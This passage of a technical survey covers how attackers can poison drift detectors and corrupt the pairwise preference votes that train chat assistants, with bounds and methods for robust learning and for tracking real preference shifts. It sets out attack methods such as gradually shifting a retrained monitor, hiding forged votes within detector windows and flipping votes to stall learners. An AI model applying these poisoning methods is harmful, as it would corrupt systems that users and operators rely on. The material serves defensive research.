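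The forged points push the centre forward at a constant rate. The honest points pull it back, harder the further it has moved. Progress stops where the two balance, at

$$D=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

An attacker who controls 20% of the data can move the centre by at most a quarter of a radius on average, even with unlimited time. With half the data, the limit is one radius. The same formula gave the largest gap between two true vote rates that a forger can hide.

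Limiting the attacker's share of the data protects the detector much better than a speed limit alone, which only changes how long a patient attacker takes to reach the target. If the honest average drifts and then settles at a new value, the same calculation puts the centre within $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ radii of that value. The detector can therefore follow real change as fast as its memory allows, while the attacker can add only a bounded error.

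The result assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call artificial. In practice, as the centre moves, the detector starts to reject honest points on the far side, which then stop pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap on false alarms as a second safeguard, so the operator stops the learning when the detector rejects too many honest points. They report that experiments with real web traffic and real exploits confirmed their bounds. But the detector also rejects honest points when the honest data drift quickly, and the cap would then freeze the model just when it needed to follow the drift. The operator must also know which of the rejected points were honest, and can't learn this from the data alone.

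### Keeping an old baseline

A monitor can keep an attacker from shifting it gradually by comparing new data with a baseline that never changes. If the assistant rejects any share more than five points from the original 60%, no forger can push A below 55%, however long the attempt lasts. But the same limit applies to real changes in opinion. If A's true share falls by one point a week, it passes the limit in the sixth week, and from then on the assistant rejects honest votes.

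*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a test by Zizzo and colleagues on two sets of recordings from the same industrial testbed. The testbed had drifted so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one.

Operators can compromise by renewing the baseline periodically, say every half-year. A five-point limit then allows five points per half-year, so a forger would need a little over a year to bring A from 60% to 48%. The main gain is that long averages contain less noise. Two half-years of 26,000 votes each rarely differ by more than 0.9 points by chance, so the assistant could enforce a limit of about one point per half-year, far below the 4.4 points *a week* that the weekly comparison must allow. But the assistant would then also take about six years to follow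 a real 12-point change. Fresh votes from people known to be genuine would make a better baseline, since they change as opinion changes and the forger can't alter them.

### Detectors that were harder to shift

Some retrained detectors have withstood slow poisoning. Kravchik and Shabtai attacked industrial plant monitors built from *autoencoders*. These neural networks compress their input and then try to reconstruct it, doing well on familiar data and badly on unfamiliar data. In the version Kravchik and colleagues describe, the monitor takes the largest reconstruction error across all sensors at each moment and raises an alarm when this error stays above a threshold for a whole time window.

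The attacker controls one or more sensors and might want to report a low water level in a full tank so that the controller lets it overflow. To prepare, the attacker feeds the monitor false readings that approach the planned attack in small steps. Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two programs to choose these readings. One interpolates between ordinary readings and the attack, and the other works backwards through training to compute how each false reading would alter the learned model.

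Both programs could poison small artificial examples, but only for a few types and sizes of attack. On SWaT, a widely used dataset from a water-treatment testbed, the monitor resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks. Its resistance is more impressive because the attacker knew everything about the monitor, including its learned parameters and retraining schedule.

A later 2020 paper by Kravchik and colleagues, with Biggio as a third author, contradicted this finding. It used the same two kinds of program and reported successful poisoning on both artificial and real industrial data. Slow poisoning can therefore be difficult, as the February result shows, but that difficulty does not guarantee protection.

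The attack is difficult partly because the attacker must avoid raising an alarm with any false reading while also ensuring that the retrained monitor still accepts ordinary data, or the operators will notice a flood of false alarms. Physics probably adds to the difficulty. The water level in a tank has to agree with the pumps and valves around it, and an attacker with one sensor cannot falsify those. Votes are far less constrained, because no physical law ties forged votes for B on one question to the votes on the next.

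### Change too slow to register

A monitor can miss gradual change even if it never retrains on the changed data. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (Hong, preprint, March 2026) tested this with four simulated walking robots. Each robot had a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings, and large prediction errors were supposed to reveal that something was wrong. Hong trained each world model in advance and did not retrain it during the tests.

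Each run lasted 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong moved the robot's velocity readings further from their true values by a fixed amount per step. Hong tested 16 rates, from 0.0001 to 0.5 per step, with 80 runs for each condition. Of the three kinds of alarm, one tracked the running average of the prediction errors, another tracked their variance, and the third flagged unusually large individual errors.

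The alarms went from almost never detecting a slide to almost always detecting it within a narrow range of slide rates. That range varied with the robot and the alarm settings. With the running-average alarm, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004 per step for the HalfCheetah robot, and between 0.007 and 0.012 for Hopper. Larger world models made better predictions but did not detect slower slides. For a third robot, Walker2d, the alarms went off in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no slide.

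Hong describes the tipping point as a rate of drift, but the experiment doesn't separate rate from total distance. Each run ended 700 steps after the drift began, so a drift of 0.0003 per step added up to 0.21. If the alarms responded to the total, a longer run would have detected slower drift. A fixed baseline would then eventually catch a steady attacker, because the distance from it keeps growing.

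Hong claims that no alarm detected readings that swung back and forth around the truth, even at the highest setting. The comparison with steady slides is uneven, though, because at the same nominal setting of 0.01, a steady slide reaches 7 by the end of the run, while the swing never exceeds 0.01. Hong argues that upward and downward errors cancel over a cycle, but the third alarm checked squared errors one at a time, and these cannot cancel. A simpler explanation may be that the swings were too small to detect.

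Hopper also showed that an alarm can come too late. With a slide of 0.05 per step it fell over after 25 steps on average, and the alarm needed about 50 steps of data. (Hopper was a shaky subject: it fell in roughly half the runs even with almost no slide.)

### Changes that two windows cannot show

There is a firmer result for regular swings. Most drift detectors compare data from two time windows. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025) describes two classes of change that this comparison can miss.

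A detector may miss a change because it compares the wrong property of the data. Suppose that in both of the last two months, half the users liked answer A and half liked answer C. In the first month the same people liked both answers, and in the second nobody liked both. A test that looks at each answer separately measures 50% both times and misses the change. Detectors that track only a prediction model's accuracy have a similar weakness, because the data can change while the accuracy stays the same.

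A detector may also miss a change because of the time windows it compares. Suppose B always does better at weekends, and the detector compares each week with the week before. Both windows contain one weekend, so the totals agree. Hinder and colleagues prove that two adjacent sliding windows of length $l$ miss every pattern that repeats with period $l$, even with unlimited data. If the reference window is fixed at the start, the detector misses a repeating pattern only when the pattern's average equals that of the reference. If the reference window keeps growing, the detector can miss only changes that finish before its first comparison.

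Tests of these predictions used artificial streams of 1,000 points, with 500 runs for each setting. On a repeating pattern, a detector with two sliding windows found no strong evidence of change, and its smallest p-value stayed above 0.27 in nine runs out of ten. With a growing reference window, the p-values were practically zero. The results matched the predictions in all but one case.

These gaps can be useful when operators choose them. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows a daily and weekly rhythm. Their detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but mostly flagged the leak when it used one-week windows.

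A forger who knows the window length can use the same gap. If a script was already voting for B every weekend when monitoring began, a week-by-week comparison never detects it. Running several detectors with different windows helps, because a change must then go undetected by all of them, but it also produces more alarms about real changes in preference.

### A detector trained to resist forged drift

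Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a detector that reacts to real drift and ignores forged drift. In an *instance-based* attack, one of the two types of forgery they distinguish, the attacker injects single false examples, such as real examples with the wrong label. They report that these examples do not cause a false alarm but can slow or exaggerate the response to a real change. An outlier filter may catch the examples when there are few of them.

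In a *concept-based* attack, the false examples agree with one another and form a believable pattern. For the chat assistant, this could mean hundreds of accounts that all prefer short answers, as a new group of real users might. Such an attack can trigger a false alarm or cancel out a real change. Korycki and Krawczyk expect it to get past any method that looks for outliers or noise.

A false alarm can do lasting damage, because many systems respond to a drift alarm by replacing their model with one trained on the most recent data. After a false alarm, that data includes forged examples, and the system has lost the model it trained on genuine data. In systems that pay experts to label selected examples, forged ones also use up the labelling budget, even when the experts recognise them as forged.

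Their detector is a *restricted Boltzmann machine*, a small neural network that learns a compressed summary of the stream and, like an autoencoder, tries to reconstruct each new example from it. For an example with features $x_i$ and a label written as zeros and a single one, $y_k$, the error is

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\tilde x_i)^2+\sum_k (y_k-\tilde y_k)^2},$$

where the tilde marks the reconstructed values. The detector averages this error over small batches and fits a line through the averages to see whether they are rising. Because the network keeps learning, it adapts to the current state of the stream. To limit the effect of forgeries, Korycki and Krawczyk altered the training procedure and the network's energy function (which scores how well its parts fit together) so that corrupted examples have less influence.

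They also propose a score, Relative Loss of Robustness, which combines the damage to a detector's performance across several levels of injected forgery into one number. They report high robustness on both fully and sparsely labeled streams. Like any such score, it measures resistance only to the attacks the experimenters chose to inject.

The reconstruction error cannot separate forged drift from real drift, because it measures how unfamiliar an example is, and the first honest votes from a new audience are as unfamiliar as forged ones. The protection has to come from the altered training, which reduces the influence of examples that look corrupted next to the rest. This relies on Korycki and Krawczyk's stated assumption that real drift becomes more and more present as the stream goes on, while attacks may come and go and usually make up only a small part of the data.

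The detector uses the size and persistence of a change to identify real drift. But gradual real drift also starts small, perhaps in 5% of the examples. Training that discounts small groups of odd examples will discount these too, so the detector will respond later to a real change. An attacker who starts at 5%, grows steadily and does not stop will produce a change with the size and persistence that the detector associates with real drift. Only a limit on the attacker's share, or on the total budget, rules that out.

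Korycki and Krawczyk see a related problem with the usual remedy of training a model on artificial attacks. An example that counts as an attack today may become valid after the data stream drifts. A model that has learned to reject it will then reject honest data.

Real drift is harder to copy when the feedback stream records more data. With a single yes-or-no question, a forger has to reproduce only one number. If the stream also contains the wording of the questions, the time of each vote and each user's answers to other questions, a careless forger will get some of the relationships between these wrong, and a trained detector may notice. A forger who replays the recorded behaviour of real users who prefer B will get most of those relationships right.

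## Learning from pairwise choices when some are flipped

A chat assistant decides which answers to show, so its choices determine what it can learn from users' votes. Theorists call this a *bandit* problem, in which a learner picks from several options each round and gets feedback only on what it picked. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) started a line of research on attacks against such learners. This research assumes that true preferences never change and that the attacker has a limited corruption budget $C$.

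### From multiplying to adding

In Lykouris and colleagues' model, $C$ is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the attacker makes to any option's reward. Even a small $C$ can make a standard learner fail. For example, one common method tests all options in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse. An attacker can get the best option dropped by corrupting a few early rounds, and the number needed grows only with $\log T$.

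As a remedy, Lykouris and colleagues propose running several learners side by side. A learner that handles a random 1% of the rounds receives only about 1% of the corruption, so it learns slowly but is hard to mislead. When it rejects an option, the faster learners must drop that option too.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) describes a learner that never drops an option. It works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last, and uses only the previous epoch's results to decide how often to test each option. Options that look bad still get a few tests, so a good option can recover from a bad start.

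With $K$ options, and with $\Delta_i$ for the amount by which option $i$ falls short of the best one, the two regret bounds are, apart from logarithms and constants,

$$KC\sum_i\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\quad\text{(Lykouris)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad KC+\sum_i\frac{1}{\Delta_i}\quad\text{(Gupta)}.$$

The older bound multiplies the term for learning without corruption by the amount of corruption, while the newer bound adds the two. For two options 0.1 apart and a corruption budget of 100, the older formula gives 2,000 and the newer one gives 210.

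Neither learner needs $C$ as an input. Both choose options partly at random, and the attacker must act before the draw, so some of the corruption falls on options the learner doesn't test in that round.

### Giving uncertain comparisons less weight

Di and colleagues remove this protection by assuming a strong adversary, which acts after seeing the user's vote. Their learner also has to handle a different question in each round. It can do so because every answer has $d$ known features, such as length or tone, and the answer's score is a weighted sum of them, with weights $\theta$ that the learner has to estimate.

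Write $z_i$ for the difference between the features of the two answers in round $i$, and $o_i$ for the recorded choice (1 for the first answer, 0 for the other). The chance of a genuine vote for the first answer is $\sigma(z_i\cdot\theta)$, where $\sigma$ can be the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. The learner solves

$$\lambda\theta+\sum_{i<t}w_i\,\big[\sigma(z_i\cdot\theta)-o_i\big]\,z_i=0 .$$

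Without the $w_i$ this would be ordinary maximum likelihood, with a small term $\lambda\theta$ to keep the estimate stable. The protection comes from the weights:

$$w_i=\min\Big\{1,\frac{\alpha}{u_i}\Big\},\qquad u_i=\sqrt{z_i^{\top}\Sigma_i^{-1}z_i}.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ records how much evidence the learner has about each combination of features, so the uncertainty $u_i$ is large when few earlier comparisons resembled this one.

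If the learner has compared thousands of pairs that differ in length but none that differ in humour, a single flipped vote about humour could decide whether it treats jokes as good or bad, while one about length would hardly change its estimate. The weight limits the effect of each flip to about $\alpha$, so $C$ flips can add at most $\alpha C$ to the error. Di and colleagues set $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/C$, which keeps this error no larger than sampling noise.

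The weight doesn't depend on the vote itself, so honest votes on unfamiliar comparisons also count for less. If the learner keeps comparing the same two answers and $C$ is 100, the first vote gets about 2% of full weight, and votes reach full weight only after about $2C^2$ (20,000) comparisons. The learner compensates by favoring unfamiliar comparisons, picking the pair with the highest total estimated score plus a bonus proportional to $u_i$.

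### What the budget costs

When the learner knows $C$, Di and colleagues prove that its regret is at most of order

$$\frac{d\sqrt T+dC}{\kappa},$$

again apart from logarithms. Here $\kappa$ is the smallest slope that the curve $\sigma$ has within the allowed range of scores. They also prove that for any learner there is some problem on which regret reaches this order, so no cleverer method can improve the bound in general.

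A simple attack shows why some regret in proportion to $C$ is unavoidable. Suppose 60% of users prefer A. Whenever the learner compares A with B, the attacker flips one in six of the votes for A, so the recorded votes split evenly. If 60% preferred B instead, the attacker could produce the same even split. The votes then contain no information about which answer is better, and in one of the two cases the learner loses at least 0.41 a round on average, which is the score gap between the answers. The attack flips an average of one vote per ten comparisons, so 1,000 flips last for at least 10,000 rounds and cause a regret of about 4,000.

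Whether this matters depends on how $C$ compares with $\sqrt T$. The learner incurs regret of order $\sqrt T$ even on clean data, because it has to try inferior answers to find the best one. The table shows $(\sqrt T+C)/T$, the average regret per round, leaving out $d$, $\kappa$ and constants.

| Corruption over the whole run | 10,000 rounds | 1 million rounds | 100 million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
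| none | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| $C=\sqrt T$ | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| $C$ = 1% of $T$ | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.0101 |
| $C$ = 10% of $T$ | 0.11 | 0.101 | 0.1001 |

Corrupting up to $\sqrt T$ of the $T$ rounds at most doubles the regret, and the average regret per round still falls towards zero as $T$ grows. If the attacker corrupts a fixed share of the rounds, as the contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ allows, the average stops falling at about that share, and the learner never settles on the best answer. At 1,000 votes a week, collecting a million votes takes 19 years. Over those million votes, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, and an attacker who forges 200 votes a week reaches that total in five weeks.

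A learner that doesn't know $C$ must choose a tolerance $\bar C$. As long as the actual number of flips stays below $\bar C$, the bound holds with $\bar C$ in place of $C$, so setting $\bar C$ at $\sqrt T$ adds little to the bound. If the attacker exceeds the tolerance, regret may grow in proportion to $T$. Di and colleagues cite a proof that when the attacker sees the learner's choices, no learner can combine near-optimal regret on clean data with useful protection against far more than $\sqrt T$ flips.

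Dividing by $\kappa$ can matter more than either term. For the logistic curve, $1/\kappa$ is about 10 if scores can differ by up to 2, but about 400 if they can differ by up to 6. Di and colleagues remove $\kappa$ from the $\sqrt T$ term by refining the algorithm to use the slope at the scores being compared instead of the smallest slope anywhere. The corruption term keeps its $1/\kappa$ because the attacker can save its flips for lopsided comparisons, where almost everyone makes the same choice and one surprising vote therefore implies a large change in the scores.

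### Errors that shrink over time

People who give feedback also make honest mistakes, and they may make fewer as they learn what they like. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, asked whether such errors are easier to handle than an attack. In their model an error $c_t$ shifts the difference in value that the user perceives between two options:

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(s(a)-s(b)+c_t\big),\qquad |c_t|\le t^{\rho-1}$$

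The error in round $t$ is at most $t^{\rho-1}$ (up to a constant), with $\rho$ between 0 and 1. For $\rho=0.75$ and a constant of 1, the largest possible error falls from 1 in the first round to 0.1 in round 10,000 and 0.03 in round one million. The total error over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^\rho$.

Cheng and colleagues prove that every learner's worst-case regret is at least of order $d\max\{\sqrt T,T^\rho\}$, even if the learner knows $\rho$. After a million rounds with $\rho=0.75$, that is about 32,000 per dimension, compared with 1,000 without errors. Earlier lower bounds have the same order for attackers who have the same total budget but can spend it at any time. Cheng and colleagues say only that their result "hints" that honest error is no easier to handle than an attack. In their setting, the options form a continuum with a single best point and errors shift perceptions instead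 of flipping choices, so the earlier bounds don't carry over directly.

The proof uses only small errors, not the larger ones that the model permits at the start. Suppose the ideal answer is either longer or shorter than average by a small amount $\beta$, and all available answers lie within $\beta$ of the average. Errors of size $\beta^2$ are enough to hide whether the ideal is longer or shorter, and a learner that can't tell loses about $\beta^2$ a round. If $\beta^2$ is set to $T^{\rho-1}$, the smallest error limit in any round, the errors stay within the limit throughout, and the loss over $T$ rounds is about $T^\rho$.

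These errors are small, but they all point in the most harmful direction. Independent errors would mostly cancel out. However, honest people can share a bias, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer because it looks more thorough, and the resulting errors add up. A better guarantee therefore requires knowing that the mistakes aren't all biased the same way, as well as that they are honest and shrinking.

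Cheng and colleagues match their lower bound with an algorithm that moves its guess a small step after each comparison and takes smaller steps when $\rho$ is larger. If the errors follow no known pattern, smaller steps tolerate more corruption but increase regret on clean data. Over a million rounds, the usual steps keep regret near 1,000 on clean data and give some guarantee for total corruption below about 32,000. Smaller steps can raise that limit to about 178,000, but regret on clean data then rises to at least the order of 32,000.

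### Votes that arrive late

Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context under Unknown Delays*, extends Di and colleagues' approach to feedback that arrives after an unknown delay. The learner may also discover some features only after it has shown the options, such as how warm a delivered meal was. If it can learn to predict these features quickly enough, the regret is of order

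$$d\,(\sqrt T+C+D).$$

For random delays, $D$ is their average length in rounds. If an attacker sets the delays, $D$ is the square root of their total length, so 10,000 rounds of delay have about the same effect as 100 flipped votes.

The weight formula barely changes. It counts a comparison as evidence as soon as the learner shows the pair, even if the vote is still missing, and $\alpha$ is now proportional to $1/(C+D)$. Each weight is fixed before the vote arrives, so an attacker can't alter it by delaying the vote. In Oh's simulations with $C=25$, this algorithm had lower regret than Di and colleagues' algorithm, which doesn't account for delay.

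The same weight handles both problems without identifying either. This works because preferences are fixed, so a late vote is as informative as a prompt one. If preferences can change, a late vote may reflect one the voter no longer holds.

### Explaining away unlikely labels

Chat assistants usually learn from a stored set of comparisons through a *reward model*, a network that learns to score answers so that the preferred ones score higher. Bukharin and colleagues assume that corruption in such a set is *sparse*, meaning that it affects few of the labels. They give each label its own correction $\delta_i$, which stands for the annotator's error:

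$$P(\text{recorded choice})=\sigma(g_i+\delta_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the score of the recorded winner minus that of the loser. Each correction incurs a penalty $\tau|\delta_i|$, so most stay at zero. For given scores the best correction is

$$\delta_i=\max\Big\{\log\Big(\frac1\tau-1\Big)-g_i,\;0\Big\}.$$

In ordinary training, a label pulls on the scores with a strength of $1-\sigma(g_i)$, the probability the model gave the opposite choice. The correction caps this pull at $\tau$. With $\tau$ at one half, the cap applies to every vote against the current favourite. If the model expects 90% of people to choose A, a vote for B pulls with a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.9.

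Bukharin and colleagues prove that with $s$ corrupted labels out of $n$, the squared error in the scores is at most of order $s/n$ plus the usual sampling error. For this bound to approach zero, the corrupted share must shrink as the data grow, much as $C$ must grow more slowly than $T$. However, the theorem gives little reason to prefer the method, because it sets the penalty so high that the best correction is zero for every label, so the guarantee applies equally to ordinary training.

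In experiments on simulated robot tasks with three kinds of artificial labelling error, the method beat ordinary training on average in all but one setting, although the results often overlapped. On two real datasets, it applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. When another language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, compared the resulting answers with those of the starting model, the new answers won 64% of the time for dialogue and 62% for summaries, compared with 60% and 58% for ordinary training. The judge also agreed less often with the labels that had received corrections, which could mean that they were mistakes or that they came from people with unusual tastes.

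Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow a constant share $\varepsilon$ of comparisons to be corrupted. Their method fits the scores, sets aside the share $\varepsilon$ of labels that are least likely under the fit, and repeats until the fit hardly improves. More data can't remove the remaining error, which scales between roughly $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\varepsilon$, depending on how well the data cover the possible behaviours.

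### When the change is real

These methods assume fixed preferences, so they count a real change as corruption. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a restaurant that becomes less attractive during construction next door, and their model counts the dip toward $C$. That works for a short disturbance, but a permanent change keeps using up the budget. If support for A falls by 12 points, the effect is the same as an attacker altering 12% of all later votes, or 120 a week at 1,000 votes a week. A budget of 1,000 runs out in the ninth week.

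Methods that discount unlikely labels also discount the first honest reports of a change in preference. Suppose a reward model has 9,000 old votes, 90% of them for A. If opinion then reverses and only 10% of 1,000 new votes are for A, these methods would discount the 900 new votes for B.

| Method | Estimated support for A before the new votes | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit | 90% | 82% |
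| Corrections with $\tau=1/2$ | 94% | 89% |
| Setting aside the least likely 10% | close to 100% | 91% |

All three estimates are far too high because the old votes outnumber the new ones, and the two robust methods make the error worse. The corrections treat each of the 900 new votes for B as partly an annotator's mistake. Mandal and colleagues' rule sets aside 1,000 of the 1,800 votes for B, old and new together. Both methods also exaggerated A's lead before anything changed, because an honest minority looks like a small amount of corruption. Oh warns practitioners about the risk of filtering out legitimate minority feedback.

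Di and colleagues' learner discounts unfamiliar comparisons instead. If a new group of users starts asking questions unlike earlier ones, their first votes get little weight, whatever they choose. If opinion reverses on a familiar question, new votes could get full weight, but the learner may no longer collect any that are useful. Regret counts both answers shown, so once the learner is confident that A is best, it shows A twice. A vote between two identical answers carries no information, so if people ask only this question, the learner will never detect the change.

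Gupta and colleagues' learner keeps testing every option and bases its choices only on votes from the previous epoch, so it can in principle recover from a real change in preferences as well as from an attack. But its epochs get longer, and the last one takes roughly three quarters of the run. If preferences change early in that epoch, the learner collects honest votes about the change until the run ends and never acts on them. A learner built for changing preferences has to limit how long it relies on old votes.

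## Learning from pairwise choices when preferences really move

Another line of research assumes that every vote is honest and that preferences change. Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, consider a learner with $K$ options. The chance that a user prefers $a$ to $b$ in round $t$, written $P_t(a,b)$, can change between rounds.

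They measure regret in probabilities instead of Bradley–Terry scores. If $i$ is the best option in round $t$, showing $a$ and $b$ costs

$$\tfrac12\big[P_t(i,a)+P_t(i,b)-1\big].$$

While 60% of users prefer A to B, the regret per round is 0.1 for showing B twice, 0.05 for showing one of each, and zero for showing A twice. If A's support falls to 48%, B becomes the best option, and the regret for showing A twice rises to 0.02 per round.

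### Number of changes and total change

If preferences could change completely in every round, old votes would be useless, so any guarantee needs some limit on change. Saha and Gupta analyse two limits. One is the number of switches, meaning rounds in which any preference changes, however slightly. With $S-1$ switches, the run consists of $S$ stretches of constant preferences. The other is the variation budget, which for many options adds up the largest change in any pair's preference:

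$$\sum_{t=2}^{T}\max_{a,b}|P_t(a,b)-P_{t-1}(a,b)|\le V .$$

Apart from logarithms and constants, they prove that the best achievable dynamic regret is $\sqrt{SKT}$ under the first limit and $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ under the second.

The first formula follows from the regret for learning fixed preferences, which is about $\sqrt{Kn}$ over $n$ rounds. If each of the $S$ stretches lasts $T/S$ rounds, learning afresh in each one gives a total regret of about $S\sqrt{KT/S}$, or $\sqrt{SKT}$.

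The second formula can be derived by considering a learner that starts afresh every $n$ rounds. Its regret from learning totals $(T/n)\sqrt{Kn}$, and preference changes within the blocks add at most about $nV$. Shorter blocks discard more votes that are still valid but rely on fewer outdated ones. The two terms are equal when $n=K^{1/3}(T/V)^{2/3}$, which gives the formula.

With two options and a million rounds, fixed preferences cost about 1,400. The table applies the two formulas to three kinds of change.

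| What happens to A's support | Regret from the number of switches | Regret from the variation budget |
|---|---|---|
| One overnight fall from 60% to 48% | 2,000 | 6,200 |
| The same fall, spread evenly over 1,200 rounds | 49,000 | 6,200 |
| 500 such overnight falls at regular intervals, each followed by a full recovery | 45,000 | 62,000 |

Counting switches works well for rare, abrupt changes, and the variation budget for slow ones. Neither helps much in the last row. Ignoring the changes and always choosing A would lose 0.02 in half of the rounds, or 10,000 in total, which is less than the loss either guarantee allows.

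Saha and Gupta's learner runs two copies of a standard bandit method against each other. One copy picks the first answer and the other picks the second, and each earns a point when its answer wins. Each copy gives every answer a weight that grows with its wins, and usually picks answers in proportion to their weights. In a small share of rounds, it ignores the weights and picks at random. That share is about 0.9% with two answers and ten stretches in a million rounds. After every round it adds a tiny fraction of the total weight to each answer's weight, so an answer that has been losing for a long time can recover quickly. Di and colleagues' learner lacks this protection and can stop comparing A with B altogether.

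However, the learner must know $S$ or $V$ in advance. If it doesn't know $S$, the guarantee worsens to $S\sqrt{KT}$, which for ten stretches is 14,000 instead of 4,500. In simulations where preferences took occasional small random steps, the learner did only slightly better than a version without the added weight.

### Testing for a change

A learner can also look for changes and start over when it finds one. In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022) built such a method around an ordinary dueling bandit algorithm. It sets aside a fixed share of rounds for test comparisons, which cycle through all the pairs. For each pair, it keeps the most recent test results and compares the older half with the newer half. If the two halves' win counts differ by more than a threshold, it discards everything it has learned.

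Suppose one 12-point change is expected in a million rounds. The recommended settings use about 11,500 test votes in each window, taken from one round in 18. The chance of a false alarm while preferences stay fixed is then at most 0.2%, and the assistant is almost certain to detect the change within about 104,000 rounds. At 1,000 votes a week, that is two years. A 60-point change takes about 21,000 rounds to detect, or five months. Choosing these settings requires knowing the length of the run, the number of changes and the size of the smallest one.

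Testing adds less regret if the learner is scored only on the better of the two options it shows, a measure called *weak regret*. This suits an assistant whose users read both answers and use the one they prefer. The assistant can keep showing the answer it currently rates best and test others beside it without adding regret.

Kolpaczki and colleagues use this in a method that pits the current favourite against one challenger after another. A match ends when either answer reaches a set number of wins. That number grows as the favourite wins more matches and drops back when a challenger wins. If the best answer always leads by at least ten points, the first match requires 67 wins and the thousandth requires 395. Running the method doesn't require knowing the length of the run or the number of changes, but it does require knowing the smallest lead, which determines how long the matches last.

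In simulations, both methods had lower regret than algorithms designed for fixed preferences. The regret of those algorithms jumped each time preferences changed, and later jumps were larger. The test was fairly easy, though, because some preferences moved by 60 points each time and the changes were evenly spaced.

### Changes worth following

In *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (2023), Suk and Agarwal ignore preference changes that do little harm. They take their definition of a significant shift from *ANACONDA* (2022), in which Buening and Saha had already built a learner that achieves near-optimal regret without knowing how often the best option changes.

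An option has *significant regret* if its total regret over some interval of $n$ rounds reaches $\sqrt{Kn}$, roughly the regret from learning afresh over that interval. A *significant shift* happens once every option has had significant regret since the last such shift, so no option was safe to keep.

If support for A falls to 48% overnight, A loses 0.02 a round, or $0.02n$ over $n$ rounds. That total reaches the threshold for a significant shift, $\sqrt{2n}$, after 5,000 rounds. If opinion recovers sooner, the fall doesn't count as a significant shift.

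In the last row of the table, A loses 0.01 a round on average, so its regret becomes significant after about 20,000 rounds. A million rounds therefore contain 1,000 switches but only about 50 significant shifts. If a learner could achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KLT}$, where $L$ is the number of significant shifts, its regret would be about 10,000, the same as if it always chose A.

Suk and Agarwal prove that a learner can do this without knowing $L$, up to logarithmic factors, if preferences meet two conditions in every round. Suppose $i$ ranks above $j$ and $j$ above $k$, and let $m$ be the amount by which one option's probability of beating another exceeds 50%.

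- *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires $m(i,k)$ to be at least as large as both $m(i,j)$ and $m(j,k)$.
- The *stochastic triangle inequality* requires $m(i,k)$ to be no larger than $m(i,j)+m(j,k)$.

The Bradley–Terry model always satisfies both transitivity and the triangle inequality. If 60% prefer $i$ to $j$ and 60% prefer $j$ to $k$, the model implies that 69% prefer $i$ to $k$. That is 19 points above 50%, between the minimum of 10 that transitivity requires and the maximum of 20 that the triangle inequality allows.

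If either condition can fail, no learner can guarantee low regret, even when there are no significant shifts. To see why, suppose the assistant can give a short answer, a long answer or a joke. In each round, a coin toss decides whether all users prefer the short answer to the long one or the reverse. Almost half of users rank the joke first, almost half rank it last, and a few rank it in between. Over time, the votes between any two answers split evenly.

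The joke is safe because it never trails the best answer by more than a tiny margin. The short and long answers each add 0.5 to the regret in half of the rounds. But the votes would split just as evenly if the short answer divided users instead, and the coin toss decided between the long answer and the joke. So even though every vote is honest, a learner can't tell from the votes which answer is safe. Suk and Agarwal prove that any learner's regret is at least $T/8$ in some such case, or 125,000 over a million rounds.

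The triangle inequality fails here because the short answer can beat the long one by 50 points while both nearly tie with the joke. An audience with several kinds of user can therefore violate the condition, which always holds under a single set of Bradley–Terry scores.

Other research changes the goal or the kind of choice. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (2024) uses an option's *Borda score*, its average chance of beating the others, and improves on Saha and Gupta's bound for these scores. *Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (2026) covers choices along a continuous scale. It converts votes into approximate gradients, so that methods designed for arbitrarily changing losses can learn from votes.

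### Giving old labels less weight

The stored comparisons that train a chat assistant may span months or years. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) adapts *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) to such data. DPO trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the original model was.

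Their version, NS-DPO, starts from a Bradley–Terry model whose scores depend on time:

$$P(a\succ b\text{ at time }t)=\sigma\big(r(a,t)-r(b,t)\big).$$

To estimate the scores at the present time $T$, it minimises

$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma\big(r(a_i,T)-r(b_i,T)\big),$$

where users preferred $a_i$ to $b_i$ at time $t_i$. The *discount parameter* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and each step back in time multiplies a label's weight by $\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.95$, a label 20 steps older than the newest ones has 36% of their weight, and one 99 steps older has 0.6%.

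Over a long record, the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the weight of the newest step, so the effective memory at $\gamma=0.95$ is about 20 steps. With one label per step, that is about 20 labels, and a weighted estimate of 60% support would have a standard error of eight percentage points. Son and colleagues' largest tests of this setting spread 10,000 labels over 100 steps, or 100 per step, so the effective memory is about 2,000 labels.

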